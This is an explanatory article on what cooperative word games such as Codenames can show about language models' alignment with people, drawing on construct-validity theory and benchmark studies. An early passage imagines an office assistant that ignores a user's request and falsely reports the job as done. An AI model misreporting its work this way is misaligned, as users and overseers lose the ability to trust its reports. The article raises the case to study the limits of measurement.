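# What cooperative word-guessing games can and cannot reveal about AI alignment with people

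## The games, the meanings of alignment and how a test is judged

In a cooperative word-guessing game, one player knows something that a partner doesn't and can give only a short clue about it. The partner guesses, and the two win or lose together. Codenames and Wavelength are the best-known commercial versions, and psychologists have run simpler ones in the lab for decades. AI researchers use these games to test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because giving a good clue seems to require some understanding of how someone else will interpret it. Some researchers also treat high scores as evidence that a model is "aligned" with people.

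Whether that last inference works is a question about measurement as much as about AI. Psychologists have argued over similar inferences for seventy years, mostly about intelligence and personality tests, and their tools apply to word games with little change.

### Four kinds of game

The player who knows the target and gives the clue is the clue-giver. The player who must recover the target from the clue is the guesser. (Published studies use many other names, among them spymaster, speaker, listener and operative.)

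Codenames is the standard clue-giving game. Suppose six words are on the table: RIVER, SWAN, PIANO, BANK, NURSE and BOMB. Only the clue-giver sees the key, on which RIVER and SWAN are the targets, BOMB loses the game at once, and the rest are decoys that end the turn. The clue-giver says one word, which cannot be a word on the board, and the number of targets it covers. "Water, 2" fits both targets, but it also fits BANK. "Lake, 2" looks better, but a guesser who thinks of the ballet Swan Lake may pick SWAN and then PIANO. Whether "lake" is a good clue depends on the guesser. The full game has 25 words and two rival teams, each with its own clue-giver, and a guesser who picks one of the rivals' words helps the rivals.

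Spectrum-guessing games such as Wavelength replace the board with a scale between two opposites, say from quiet (0) to loud (100). Only the clue-giver sees the target, which might be at 70. If the clue is "vacuum cleaner", a guesser with an old, loud machine might choose 85, while one with a newer machine might choose 68 and score more, because points depend on the distance from the target. Researchers can therefore measure how far off a guess is, whereas a Codenames guess is either right or wrong. They can also compare whole spreads of guesses, or set them against the rational speech act model, a mathematical account of speakers and listeners who reason about each other.

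In a reference game, both players see the same set of items, and the clue-giver describes one of them so that the guesser can pick it out. If the target is a red cup and the other items are a blue cup and a red plate, "the red one" could also mean the plate, so the clue-giver should say "the red cup". Laboratory versions often use abstract shapes that have no ready names and repeat them over several rounds. A clue-giver might begin with "the one that looks like a person skating with one leg out" and by the sixth round say only "skater". The pair has settled on a convention, a short name that works because of their shared history, and someone who joined at round six might not know which shape it meant.

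Word convergence has no fixed target. Both players say a word at the same time, then each tries to predict the other's next word, and they win when they say the same one. "Ocean" and "fork" might lead to "fish" and "seafood", and then to "sushi" from both players. Each player is both clue-giver and guesser. Cazalets (2025), in *Word Synchronization Challenge*, turned this game into a test that two people, two language models or a mixed pair can play. When both players are models, the opening words need care, because two copies of one system could open with the same word and win without any coordination. Cazalets suggests the game could be useful for research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and want, but adds that its reliability as a measure of such skills needs further investigation.

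Researchers like these games for three reasons. Both players want the same thing, so a failed round suggests a misunderstanding rather than a conflict of interest. Clues are so short that the clue-giver has to bet on one reading and can't cover every possible one with a longer explanation, as chatbots tend to do. The target is set before anyone speaks, so researchers can count successes without a panel of raters.

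*Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models* (2023) used Codenames in large part because the results are easy to count. BIG-bench, a large public collection of tasks for language models, already had a Codenames task, but it covered only the guessing, and its hint words were subjective. The 2023 paper built 50 items from that data and had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, play the clue-giver first and then the guesser. This is self-play, in which one model takes both roles, as opposed to cross-play, which pairs a model with a different kind of partner, machine or human. Self-play is cheap because it needs no human judgement, but for the same reason it provides no information about people beyond what the model already contains.

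The shared aim also has a drawback. A player will look helpful whether it wants to help or helps only because the rules leave nothing else worth doing, and no score can distinguish the two.

### Three things that people call alignment

That matters because "alignment" covers several different properties, and an AI can have one of them without the others.

An AI has *shared-meaning alignment* with a person when it uses and understands words and concepts as that person does. An AI and a person have *collaborative alignment* when they come to understand each other and adapt so that they reach a joint aim. An AI has *intent alignment* when it tries to do what the people it serves want, even when it could do otherwise.

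A user asks an office assistant to "clear out the project folder before Friday", meaning that the old drafts should be moved to the archive. One assistant reads "clear out" as "delete" and wipes the drafts. It means well, as far as anyone can tell, but it has misunderstood the user. A second assistant knows exactly what the user wants, including which drafts count as old, but ignores the request and reports the job as done. Nobody would call it aligned in the sense that matters to people worried about powerful AI. A third assistant understands the words and means well, but never adjusts to the user. When the user starts calling the archive "the attic", it keeps asking which attic the user means.

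Word games test some of these properties much better than others. A clue works only if both players connect it with the same thing, so a game score comes close to measuring shared meaning. A single round with a stranger reveals little about adaptation, but many rounds with one partner can reveal it, as when the long description shrinks to "skater". Games reveal little about intent, because the instructions name the goal and the rules reward it. An AI with quite different aims would usually play the same way, so even the assistant that ignored the request would probably play Codenames very well.

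A very low game score can still be a warning, because an AI that can't work out what people mean can't reliably do what they want, even if it tries. A high score removes that worry but provides little evidence about what the AI is trying to do.

### What makes a score evidence

Nobody can directly observe an AI's grasp of what people mean. It is a *construct*, a quality that a test aims to measure through behaviour. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the construct. The classic treatment is *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955).

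Some uses of a test don't require a theory of what the test measures. In one of Cronbach and Meehl's examples, an employer gives applicants a test with blocks but doesn't care about blocks. The employer can use the scores as long as they forecast good work. Problems start when someone wants to say what the scores mean.

Suppose that test X correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) That is enough to justify using X to predict sweating, but the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs further evidence, because X might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat when they fail. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, X also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly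 at all with social class or career aims. These results are roughly what one would expect if X measured anxiety, and would be strange if it measured ambition.

The same is true of word games. An AI's Codenames score needs little defence as a predictor of its future Codenames scores, but it needs more as a measure of how well the AI understands people, because a high score could also reflect a large vocabulary or a good memory for which words appear together in text.

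Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, named the two halves of this reasoning. *Convergent evidence* means that scores agree with other measures of the same construct. *Discriminant evidence* means that they don't merely track measures of different constructs. Their classic example of failure is relevant to word games because it involves vocabulary. The George Washington Social Intelligence Test, which R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936, had a subtest on recognising people's mental states. Scores on it correlated .23 with the subtest on memory for names and faces and .31 with the subtest on sense of humour, but .47 with a vocabulary subtest from a test of general mental alertness. These correlations gave no reason to think the mental-states subtest measured social intelligence rather than verbal ability.

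Campbell and Fiske also noted that every score reflects both the quality being measured and the method used to measure it. They reprinted data from 1934 in which schoolchildren's ratings of one another for honesty correlated .74 with their ratings for courtesy, but only .12 with a word-association test of honesty. Using the same method made two different qualities look far more alike than two measures of honesty did. So if an AI does well at both Codenames and Wavelength, that is fairly weak evidence that it understands people, because both games may reward the same facility with words. Agreement between a word game and a measure quite unlike a game, such as how often an assistant misreads real requests, would be much stronger evidence.

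*Content evidence* concerns how well a test covers what it is meant to measure. Cronbach and Meehl had in mind a defined universe of material from which the tester samples systematically. A deck of Codenames cards is heavy on concrete nouns, which makes it an odd sample of the meanings that people need to share. *Predictive evidence* shows that scores forecast results outside the test, here the results of real joint work between people and AI. *Ecological evidence* concerns how closely the test situation resembles the one that matters. The test with blocks may forecast performance in a job it looks nothing like, while a realistic office simulation may forecast nothing. Codenames resembles almost no one's job, so anyone who wants to draw conclusions about work from it needs predictive evidence.

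There is no gold standard for alignment against which to check a word game, and Cronbach and Meehl thought this was normal for interesting constructs. They compared the problem to measuring temperature. People first judged heat by touch, a poor standard, and trusted the mercury column because it roughly agreed with touch. Then the column turned out to be more regular than touch (melting points, for example, barely varied on it), a physical theory explained why, and people stopped treating touch as the standard. A test can thus become more trustworthy than the standard first used to justify it, but the thermometer did so with the support of many independent regularities and a theory, and no word game has anything like that support yet.

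In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick combined the different kinds of evidence into one judgement about what scores mean. In his view, validity is a property of how scores are interpreted rather than of the test itself, because scores depend on who responds and in what setting as well as on the items. We therefore can't say whether Codenames is a valid test without specifying what it is a test of and with which partners.

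Messick described two ways for an interpretation to fail. A test can be too narrow and leave out important parts of the construct, or it can pick up influences that have nothing to do with the construct. Some of those influences make a test harder than it should be, and some make it too easy, as when a reader already knows the passage in a reading test. (A language model that met the game material during training, a problem that goes by the name of contamination, is in the same position.)

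Whether an influence on a test score is irrelevant depends on the claim the score is meant to support. Messick gives the example of skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which one might treat as a nuisance in a test of mathematical knowledge but as part of what should be measured in a test of "mathematical power", a broader notion from American teaching standards. Vocabulary works the same way in Codenames. Knowing how people use words is much of what a claim about shared-meaning alignment covers, but it is irrelevant to a claim about intent alignment. The game is also far too narrow a test of intent, because it leaves out every situation in which the AI might gain by letting its partner down.

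### Separating scores from what lies behind them

Psychologists have a standard piece of mathematics for this problem, and Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applied it to language models. The latent factor model is

*x* = *Lf* + *e*

Here *x* lists one player's scores on *p* tests, and *f* lists that player's hidden levels on *k* constructs, where *k* is smaller than *p*. *L* is a *p*-by-*k* table of each construct's weight in each test, and *e* is error specific to each test, such as the effect of a confusing instruction. Nobody observes *f*, so researchers estimate the weights from how scores rise and fall together across many players.

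Suppose there are three tests (Codenames, a reference game and a vocabulary quiz) and two constructs (understanding a partner and knowing words). The Codenames line of the equation is: score = (weight on understanding × level of understanding) + (weight on words × level of word knowledge) + error. Convergent evidence would be a positive weight on understanding for both games. Discriminant evidence would be a smaller weight on understanding for the vocabulary quiz than for either game. If the Codenames weights were 0.2 for understanding and 0.8 for words, a one-unit gain in an AI's word knowledge would raise its score four times as much as a one-unit gain in understanding its partner, so the game would mostly measure vocabulary.

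Kearns fitted models of this family to the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 sets of hard questions, which ranged from logic puzzles to sarcasm. Language models that did well on one set tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of .64 between sets. In the simplest version of the model, a single factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the sets shared. Language models with more parameters (the adjustable values usually counted to measure a model's size) tended to score higher on this factor. What looks like a general ability may therefore partly reflect size, but size can't explain all of it, because the average correlation was still .48 after Kearns subtracted the effect of size on each set.

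Kearns's own proposal explicitly lets size affect the constructs and assumes an S-shaped relation between ability and score instead of a straight line. Two large factors then replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41% and 36% of the common variance. The S-shape seems to explain most of this change, because a version with the S-shape but without size produced nearly the same split, 41% and 37%. The proposal also predicted scores on question sets Kearns had held back somewhat better than a rival method did (an average squared error of 1.16 against 1.47), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

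The warning about size holds whichever model is best. Suppose bigger models beat smaller ones both at Codenames and on some test of social understanding. The two scores will correlate across models even if Codenames measures nothing social, because size raises both. Cronbach and Meehl similarly noted that older children should do better on intelligence tests, but that an item that correlates .95 with age in an elementary school is suspect. Companies may also release only the models that did well in their internal tests, which would make the models on a public leaderboard an unrepresentative sample.

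### How well benchmark builders do

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how often developers of language model benchmarks attend to construct validity. They began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search of titles and abstracts reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, narrowed them to 522. The model had scored 84% on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses, on a sample of 50 articles labelled by humans. Then 29 expert reviewers kept 445 of the 522 articles and answered a fixed list of questions about each one, covering what the benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks it used, how they were scored and what claims the article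 made.

Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined the quality they set out to measure. Of those definitions, 47.8% were contested, meaning that the quality has many possible definitions or no clear one. Contested definitions therefore appeared in about 37% of all the articles. Alignment was the subject of 8.1% of the benchmarks, and Bean and colleagues single it out as a category where contested definitions are common, with "harmlessness" as their example. A word game that claims to measure "alignment" without explaining the term would have the same problem.

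The weakest area was statistics. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the others have little way to tell whether a model scored higher by chance. Just over half (53.4%) gave evidence that their benchmark was valid, but even an argument that the design better captured what users want could count as evidence. Of the articles, 35.2% compared their benchmark with others for similar qualities, and 32.4% compared it with human performance. Under 10% used complete real-world tasks. Word games are constructed tasks, which 40.7% of the benchmarks used at least in part.

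These percentages are approximate. One reviewer coded each article, and when a second reviewer checked 46 of them, agreement was only moderate (.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also left out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review. Still, no plausible amount of coding error would raise 16% to a level that counts as good practice.

Safety tests have much the same problem, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a narrative survey of 373 studies. Scores and safety metrics can improve while the underlying capability or alignment property stays uncertain. The survey has no pooled estimate, so it can't show how often this happens. It sensibly recommends reporting capability and robust behaviour separately rather than merging them into a single safety score. By that rule, a good Codenames result would be reported under capability.

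### From a score to a claim about alignment

A list of the kinds of validity evidence doesn't tell researchers which kind to collect, so they may collect whatever is easiest. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, proposed starting from the conclusion they want to draw. Researchers would write out every inference that leads from the score to that conclusion, with its assumptions, and then look for evidence on the most doubtful of them, since more evidence for a step that nobody doubts adds little.

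Kane's running example is a college that uses an algebra test to decide which students may take calculus. The college assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the algebra needed, and that the pass mark separates students who know enough from students who don't. Nobody seriously doubts that calculus requires algebra. The pass mark is much more open to doubt, and so is an assumption the college may never have stated, that its remedial course teaches weak students what they lack. A study would be more useful for testing these two assumptions than for confirming that calculus requires algebra.

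The inference about calculus also depends on the inference about algebra, but not the reverse. If the scores are a poor guide to who is ready for calculus, perhaps because the calculus teacher covers the necessary algebra anyway, the test may still measure algebra well. But if the test fails to measure algebra, say because the questions are so wordy that they mostly test reading, then the scores no longer support the conclusions about calculus either.

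*A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's framework, sorts the inferences into scoring, generalisation within the test setting, extrapolation to real-world performance, and implications for decisions. For an AI that plays a cooperative word game, it helps to cut the path more finely:

1. **From the score to other boards.** The AI would do about as well with fresh words, scales or shapes. This takes a decent number of boards, an estimate of uncertainty, and some assurance that the AI hasn't seen the material or its answers before.
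2. **To other partners.** An AI that succeeds with one guesser would succeed with others, including people whose associations differ from those of the first. Some studies use a model judge, a language model that stands in for the human guesser when they score clues. They need the additional assumption that the judge guesses as people would.
3. **To the skill.** The AI wins because it works out what its partner will understand. Word frequency, a big vocabulary or luck would have produced a different pattern of results. Convergent and discriminant evidence belong here.
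4. **To real joint work.** People who write, plan or fix things with the AI get better results when its game score is higher, by a margin that its general ability doesn't already explain.
5. **To a claim about alignment.** Someone has to specify which sense of the word they mean. For intent alignment they also need evidence about what the AI does when it could serve some other end.

Some claims depend on fewer of the five inferences than others. The claim that a model and its partners connect words in similar ways depends mostly on the boards and the partners. The claim that the model is safe to trust because it understands us depends on all five inferences, so small doubts add up. If each inference deserved 80% confidence and the doubts were independent, the final claim would deserve about 33%. In practice the doubts won't be independent, and most of the doubt usually concerns one inference,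 so the figure only illustrates how quickly confidence can fall. If an inference near the end fails, the earlier conclusions still hold. A score that has no bearing on an AI's intentions can still be good evidence about the word associations it shares with people, which is useful to know about any system that people talk to regularly.

*Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models* compared ways of instructing GPT-4 to play Codenames, with the model guessing from its own clues. The paper describes this set-up as one that "accurately measures the model's capability without human annotation". The paper's own method, in which GPT-4 plays several characters who confer with one another, improved the score by about 5%. If each of the 50 items simply counted as won or lost, 5% would be two or three items, and it would take a larger sample to be confident of the same gain on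 other boards. The choice of partner is a more serious problem. A clue that relied on a quirk of GPT-4's associations would have counted as a success, provided GPT-4 still had the quirk when it guessed. Only a test with a different partner can show whether a person, or even another model, would have understood the same clue.

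## Codenames scores between machines depend on the partner

The first programs to play Codenames well captured far less about language than chatbots do. They still show most clearly what a score between two machines leaves out, because a little arithmetic is enough to explain why they win.

### How a word-vector agent picks a clue

A word-vector agent stores each word as a point, given by a list of perhaps 300 numbers. Programs such as Word2Vec and GloVe compute these numbers from large amounts of text, so that words used in similar contexts lie in similar directions from the origin. The agent treats closer words as more similar, usually measuring closeness by cosine distance, 1 − cos *θ*, where *θ* is the angle between the two words' directions. The distance is 0 when the directions are the same and 1 when they are at right angles.

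*Adapting to Teammates in a Cooperative Language Game* (Archibald and Brosnahan, 2024) describes how such an agent gives a clue. It considers the 300 nearest neighbours of each target as possible clues. For each candidate, it finds the closest board word that isn't a target and drops any target farther from the candidate than that word. It then gives the clue with the most targets left, breaking ties by the smallest average distance. The guesser receives a clue and a number *k*, and picks the *k* words on the board nearest to the clue.

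This example uses the earlier six-word board, with RIVER and SWAN as the targets. The distances are invented, and NURSE and BOMB are farther away than PIANO in every row.

| Clue, and whose distances | RIVER | SWAN | BANK | PIANO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "water", clue-giver | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| "lake", clue-giver | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| "lake", a different agent | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.85 |

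For "water", the nearest wrong word is BANK at 0.45. SWAN is farther away, so the clue covers only RIVER. For "lake", both targets are closer than BANK, so the agent says "lake, 2". A guesser with the same distances picks RIVER and SWAN, but one with the distances in the last row picks RIVER and then BANK, which ends the turn.

We can tell without running any games that two copies of the same agent never make a wrong guess, because they use the same word distances. The clue-giver keeps only the targets that are closer to the clue than every non-target word, and the guesser chooses the closest words using the same distances.

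This is true whatever the numbers mean. Suppose both players replaced GloVe with a shared table that ranks the 25 board words at random for each of 10,000 possible clues. With nine targets on the board, about one clue in 2,100 would rank six targets first, so the clue-giver could expect to find four or five such clues. After that turn, three targets would remain among 19 words, and about one clue in 969 would rank those three first. The pair would usually finish in two turns, faster than any pair in the experiments below, but a person listening to the clues would understand none of them.

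### The same agent with another partner

*Codenames as a Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Stephenson, Sidji and Ronval; preprint December 2024, journal version 2025) reports the most informative comparison of machine pairs. In its single-team version of the game, a pair's score is the number of turns it takes to find all nine targets, so lower is better. A pair that picks the assassin, the word that loses the game at once, scores 25. Each pair played 100 games.

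| Clue-giver | Guesser | Mean score | Games lost | Mean turns when it won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | GloVe | 5.24 | 0% | 5.24 |
| Word2Vec | Word2Vec | 6.81 | 0% | 6.81 |
| GloVe | Word2Vec | 12.21 | 24% | 8.17 |
| o1-preview | o1-preview | 8.41 | 13% | 5.93 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 10.58 | 16% | 7.83 |
| GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 | 9.81 | 10% | 8.12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.01 | 22% | 7.06 |
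| Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.1 | 10.18 | 8% | 8.89 |

GloVe paired with itself had a much better mean score at Codenames than o1-preview, an early OpenAI model built to reason before it answers. GloVe picked no wrong words in 100 games. But when Word2Vec guessed from GloVe's clues, it picked the assassin in 24 games out of 100. The clue-giver and its method were the same in both pairings, so the first score can't have measured how good the clues were in general.

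The clues also support this. One word-vector agent offered "Perry, 2" for MEXICO and BERRY. Word2Vec offered "Deer, 3" for BUCK, BEAR and ROBIN, presumably because BEAR and ROBIN were slightly closer to "deer" than the other words on the board. A copy of the same agent can decode such clues easily, but most people can't. o1-preview gave "Hogwarts, 3" for SCHOOL, SPELL and LION, which anyone who has read Harry Potter would probably get. The word-vector agents couldn't have given that clue because "Hogwarts" wasn't in their vocabulary.

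Language models lost much less from a change of partner than GloVe and Word2Vec did. Stephenson and colleagues tried all 16 pairings of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The four self-play scores average 10.5 and the twelve cross-play scores average 10.9, compared with 6.0 and 12.3 for GloVe and Word2Vec. This counts in favour of language models, since their clues don't depend on the partner having the same list of numbers.

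The study is weaker evidence about people, because no people played in it. The four language models learned from large and probably overlapping collections of text, so they may share associations that people don't have. The study also didn't pair language models with word-vector agents, because the word-vector agents failed whenever a clue was outside their vocabulary.

### Caution and rule-following also move the score

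A loss costs 25 points and a win usually costs between 5 and 9, so the mean score depends heavily on how often a pair loses. If *q* is the share of games lost and *T* is the mean number of turns in the games won, then

mean score = (1 − *q*) × *T* + 25*q*

For o1-preview this is 0.87 × 5.93 + 25 × 0.13, or 8.41, and the losses alone account for 3.25 of it.

A player can lose less often by understanding their partner better or by giving cautious clues that cover fewer words. Llama 3.1 covered 1.3 words per clue on average and lost 8% of its games with itself, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet covered 2.0 and lost 22%. Across all 21 pairings of language models, the rank correlation between clue size and share of games lost was 0.821, so most of the difference in losses goes along with a difference in clue size.

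Llama's better mean score therefore depends on the size of the penalty for a loss. If the penalty were less than about 19 points, Sonnet would have the better mean on the same games. The gap between them, 0.83 points, is also small enough to be chance, given how widely scores varied from game to game. Comparing pairs that take similar risks is more informative. The o1-preview pair gave clues for almost as many words as Sonnet's pair did, 1.95 on average, but lost 13 games, while Sonnet's lost 22. This may be a difference in skill, although 100 games each isn't enough to be sure.

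The ranking changed when Stephenson and colleagues had two teams compete under the full rules. Sonnet was the worst of the four clue-givers in the single-team game, but in the two-team game it won 56.75% of the games in which it moved first, more than any of the others. They call Sonnet the best performer in the two-team version, though GPT-4o did slightly better in their results when games moving first and second are both counted (54.9% against 53.5%). That difference is well within chance, so Sonnet still went from last place to roughly joint first, because the two-team rules no longer rewarded caution.

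In *Ad-hoc Concept Forming in the Game Codenames*, Hakimov, Pfennigschmidt and Schlangen (2025) had one model play both roles against a scripted opponent that uncovered one of its own eight words every turn, so a team that cautiously found its nine words one at a time was bound to lose. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, won 49.2% of 130 games, and most of the models examined closely lost more often by being too slow than by hitting an assassin. The choice of words mattered more than the choice of model. The seven models examined most closely won every game they completed when all the words of a category, such as birds or kitchen utensils, belonged to the same team. When each category was spread across targets, decoys and assassin, every model won less than 30% of its games. With only ten boards in each condition, the exact percentages mean little, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

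Archibald and Brosnahan found a less arbitrary way to weigh speed against safety. They simulated thousands of races between imaginary teams and fitted a weight to each possible outcome of a turn, so that the difference between two teams' ratings predicts which would win a race. On this scale, a team that wins 94% of its single-team games in an average of 11.75 turns is about as good as one that wins 80% in 6.25 turns. The penalty for a loss then comes from the game rather than from somebody's choice of 25. The rating still describes a pair, however, and two copies of GloVe would still get a very good one.

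Scores also depend on what happens when a player breaks the rules. Stephenson and colleagues let a model try again up to ten times if its clue was illegal, and excluded six of the fifteen language models they had picked because those couldn't keep to the rules or the format. In a 2025 competition described in *MINDGAMES* (2026), by contrast, an illegal clue ended the game. Of 879 Codenames games in the final stage, 339 (38.6%) ended that way, typically because the clue-giver used one of the hidden words as the clue. In the earlier open stage, 85.4% did. *MINDGAMES* therefore treats the Codenames rankings as reflecting both strategic skill and the ability to follow constraints. Some of the stronger entries used ordinary program code to check each clue before giving it, which is sensible engineering but has nothing to do with understanding a partner.

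The language models in the tables date from 2024 and early 2025, and the competition entries from later in 2025, so these scores don't show how well the models of late 2026 play. Better models don't remove the problem with the partner, though, because a stronger model can also agree with its copy for reasons that no person shares.

### Building for a partner nobody has met

Researchers noticed the problem early. In 2019 a group that included Adam Summerville, then at Cal Poly Pomona, published a framework for Codenames agents and ran a competition with it. Archibald and Brosnahan recount that the group tested each agent with partners that used the same word vectors and with partners that used different ones. Joining the Word2Vec and GloVe vectors end to end worked best overall. Stephenson and colleagues' results suggest why this helps and when it stops helping. A clue-giver with the joined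 vectors lost 1% of its games with a GloVe partner, whose vectors it partly shared, but 21% with a Word2Vec partner, so in practice it behaved like GloVe. Summerville told Axios, for *Word games show AI's limitations*, that the next big step would be bots that come to understand their teammates over several games.

In 2021 Koyyalagunta and colleagues instead tried to make clues better for people in general. Their method, DETECT, changes how an agent scores its candidate clues. In tests with human guessers, it improved both precision (the share of the words people picked that the agent meant) and recall (the share of the words the agent meant that people found). This is better evidence about people than anything in the tables above, because a clue counted only if a person understood it. But it isn't a Codenames score, because the study didn't use the actual game, as Bills, Blaylock and Archibald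 (2024) point out in *Improving Cooperation in Language Games with Bayesian Inference and the Cognitive Hierarchy*. People identified the words behind single clues, and nobody had to decide when to stop or recover from a misunderstanding on the next turn.

The early agents had no way to recover. They took no notice of earlier turns, so an agent whose clue had just failed could give the very same clue again. Archibald and Brosnahan's agent, ACE, was the first to adapt. It contains several ordinary agents, each with its own word vectors, and chooses one of them to play each turn. The choice follows a standard rule for gamblers who face several slot machines with unknown odds. ACE picks the internal agent *i* with the highest value of

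*R*ᵢ + *c* √(log *N* / *n*ᵢ)

where *R*ᵢ is the rating that agent has earned with this partner so far, *n*ᵢ is how often ACE has used it, *N* is the total number of turns and *c* is a constant (0.5 in the experiments). The second term is a bonus for agents that ACE hasn't tried much. ACE thus starts by sampling and gradually settles on whichever agent this partner seems to understand.

Over 50 games in a row with one partner, ACE came close to the best possible choice when one of its internal agents had the same word vectors as the partner. In a harder test without that agent, ACE earned an average rating of 0.86 as clue-giver, compared with 0.63 for the single agent that did best on average across partners. These ratings imply that a team with the first score would beat a team with the second about 56% of the time. As guesser, ACE did no better than the best single agent. Fifty games is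 also a lot to ask of a human partner.

Bills and colleagues used probability to learn faster. Their clue-giver holds a set of hypotheses about how its partner represents words, and revises them after each guess by Bayes' rule:

*P*(*m* | *a*) ∝ *P*(*a* | *m*) × *P*(*m*)

Here *m* is a hypothesis about the partner and *a* is what the partner just did. In the "lake, 2" example, suppose the partner picks RIVER and then BANK. If hypotheses A and B were equally likely beforehand, and A gives those picks a 5% chance while B gives them 60%, the probability of B rises to 0.60 / 0.65, or about 92%. The next clue can then give more weight to B's distances.

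The partner may not match any hypothesis, so one version of the agent also adds random noise to its hypotheses' word vectors when it tests a clue. This favours clues that are much closer to the intended words than to the others. "Lake" is a bit risky because the clue-giver's own distances put SWAN at 0.50 and BANK at 0.66, and a small disagreement could swap them.

Each pairing played 500 games. With guessers whose word vectors were not among its hypotheses, the version with noise won 87.2% of games on average, while the best available fixed clue-giver for each guesser won 71.8%. When the guesser did match one of the hypotheses, the noise lowered the win rate from 96.0% to 86.0%, below the 92.6% of the fixed clue-givers.

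The guessers again gained much less. With unfamiliar clue-givers, the best Bayesian guesser won 53.4% of games, well below the 70.6% for the best fixed guessers. Bills and colleagues think this is because the guesser has to infer both the target words and the type of partner from the same clue, while the clue-giver already knows the targets and can use every guess to learn about the partner.

Machines can therefore adapt to unfamiliar partners, at least when giving clues. But in the ACE and Bayesian experiments, those partners were all other sets of word vectors, with fixed strategies that the designers knew in advance. People hesitate, have private associations and change their minds about what their partner is doing. DETECT was tested on people, but it didn't adapt to them.

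### Models that resemble each other do better together

Modern language models don't share a list of word distances that anyone can inspect, so the word-vector explanation may not apply to them. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on 23 models whose internal workings are open to researchers, using all 276 possible pairs, including each model with itself. To measure two models' internal similarity, the study fed both the same texts, recorded the activity in every layer, and computed how closely the patterns of similarity among the texts matched between the models. The score, averaged over layers, ranged from 0.106 for the least similar pair to 0.92 for a model paired with itself.

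The models then played a guessing game. The clue-giver chose a secret word that began with a given letter and gave a one-word hint, and the guesser, who also knew the letter, had one try. Each match had 26 rounds, one for each letter. After adjusting for each model's overall skill, Potter and colleagues estimated that the most similar pairs made about 66% more correct guesses than the least similar pairs.

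Potter and colleagues also tested whether something simpler could explain the pattern. They analyzed this game together with three games about money and numbers, accounting for whether the two models were identical, came from the same family, split text into the same units or differed in size. Similarity was still the strongest predictor. The link was strongest in the early layers, which they take to mean that a shared grasp of basic word meanings matters most. This is roughly what one would expect from GloVe and Word2Vec.

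The study doesn't show that similarity causes success, since nobody altered a model's internal representations and measured the effect. The game also favors similar models because the clue-giver picks its own secret word. If both models tend to think of "apple" for the letter A, the guesser hardly needs the hint. Codenames is better in this respect because the cards determine the targets. Even so, the finding is another reason to distrust self-play scores. Self-play pairs a model with the most similar partner it could have, so the scores are probably near the model's best.

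### The case for self-play

Self-play is cheap and needs no human raters, and anyone can repeat it. It also suits training. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026), for example, trains a single model to produce both the clues and the guesses.

Repeatability is useful, but it has limits. Stephenson and colleagues doubt that anyone could replicate their language-model results exactly, though the general trends held up when they reran the experiments. More importantly, a result can be perfectly repeatable, like the two GloVe players' 0% loss rate, and still not reflect the skill that researchers care about.

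*Consistency Without Alignment* (Huynh, 2026) found that language models can also be consistent in this empty way in a different clue game. The clue-giver sees 100 possible pairs of objects, one of which is the target, and chooses a clue from a short fixed menu. If the target is a grapefruit and a faucet, "about the size of a football" describes it best, but it also fits 468 of the 1,118 objects in the collection. "About the size of a chicken egg" fits the target less well but fits only 231 objects, so it may be the more useful clue. Huynh could calculate exactly which option describes the target best, which would help a simple guesser most, and what random choice would look like.

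Huynh tested seven language models under three scoring rules, for 21 results in total. In all 21, the model's choice depended reliably on which objects it was given, a consistency that people often cite as evidence that a model is doing the task. Yet in 8, Huynh couldn't distinguish the model from a random chooser on the measure that mattered, its position between the best description and the most useful clue. In 5, the model described the target worse than random choice would. Consistency and distance from random choice correlated at only .30. Huynh has not yet collected the matching human data, so we can't tell from this study how people would do. The results do show that a repeatable pattern needs an independent standard before it counts as skill, and self-play lacks one because it compares the model only with itself.

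Testing without human raters is reasonable when the question is how well two AI agents coordinate with each other. Self-play is also useful for finding faults. GPT-4o once gave "Picnic, 2" when its remaining targets were PLATE, TRUNK and BEACH and the decoy JAM was still on the board. The guesser took PLATE and then JAM, and it is clear without human raters that the clue was bad. Failures in self-play are more informative than successes, because the partner is about as favourable as a partner can be. Self-play results don't support claims about people, and neither do results from a model judge used in place of a human guesser.

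Testing each model only with itself is also cheaper. Four models need four sets of games this way, while testing every ordered pairing takes sixteen. Stephenson and colleagues spent about $864 on paid models, including $288 on 100 games by the o1-preview pair. They ran o1-preview only with itself because it was so expensive, so the language model with the best score in the study was never tested with a different partner.

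## Whose associations an AI matches in Codenames Duet

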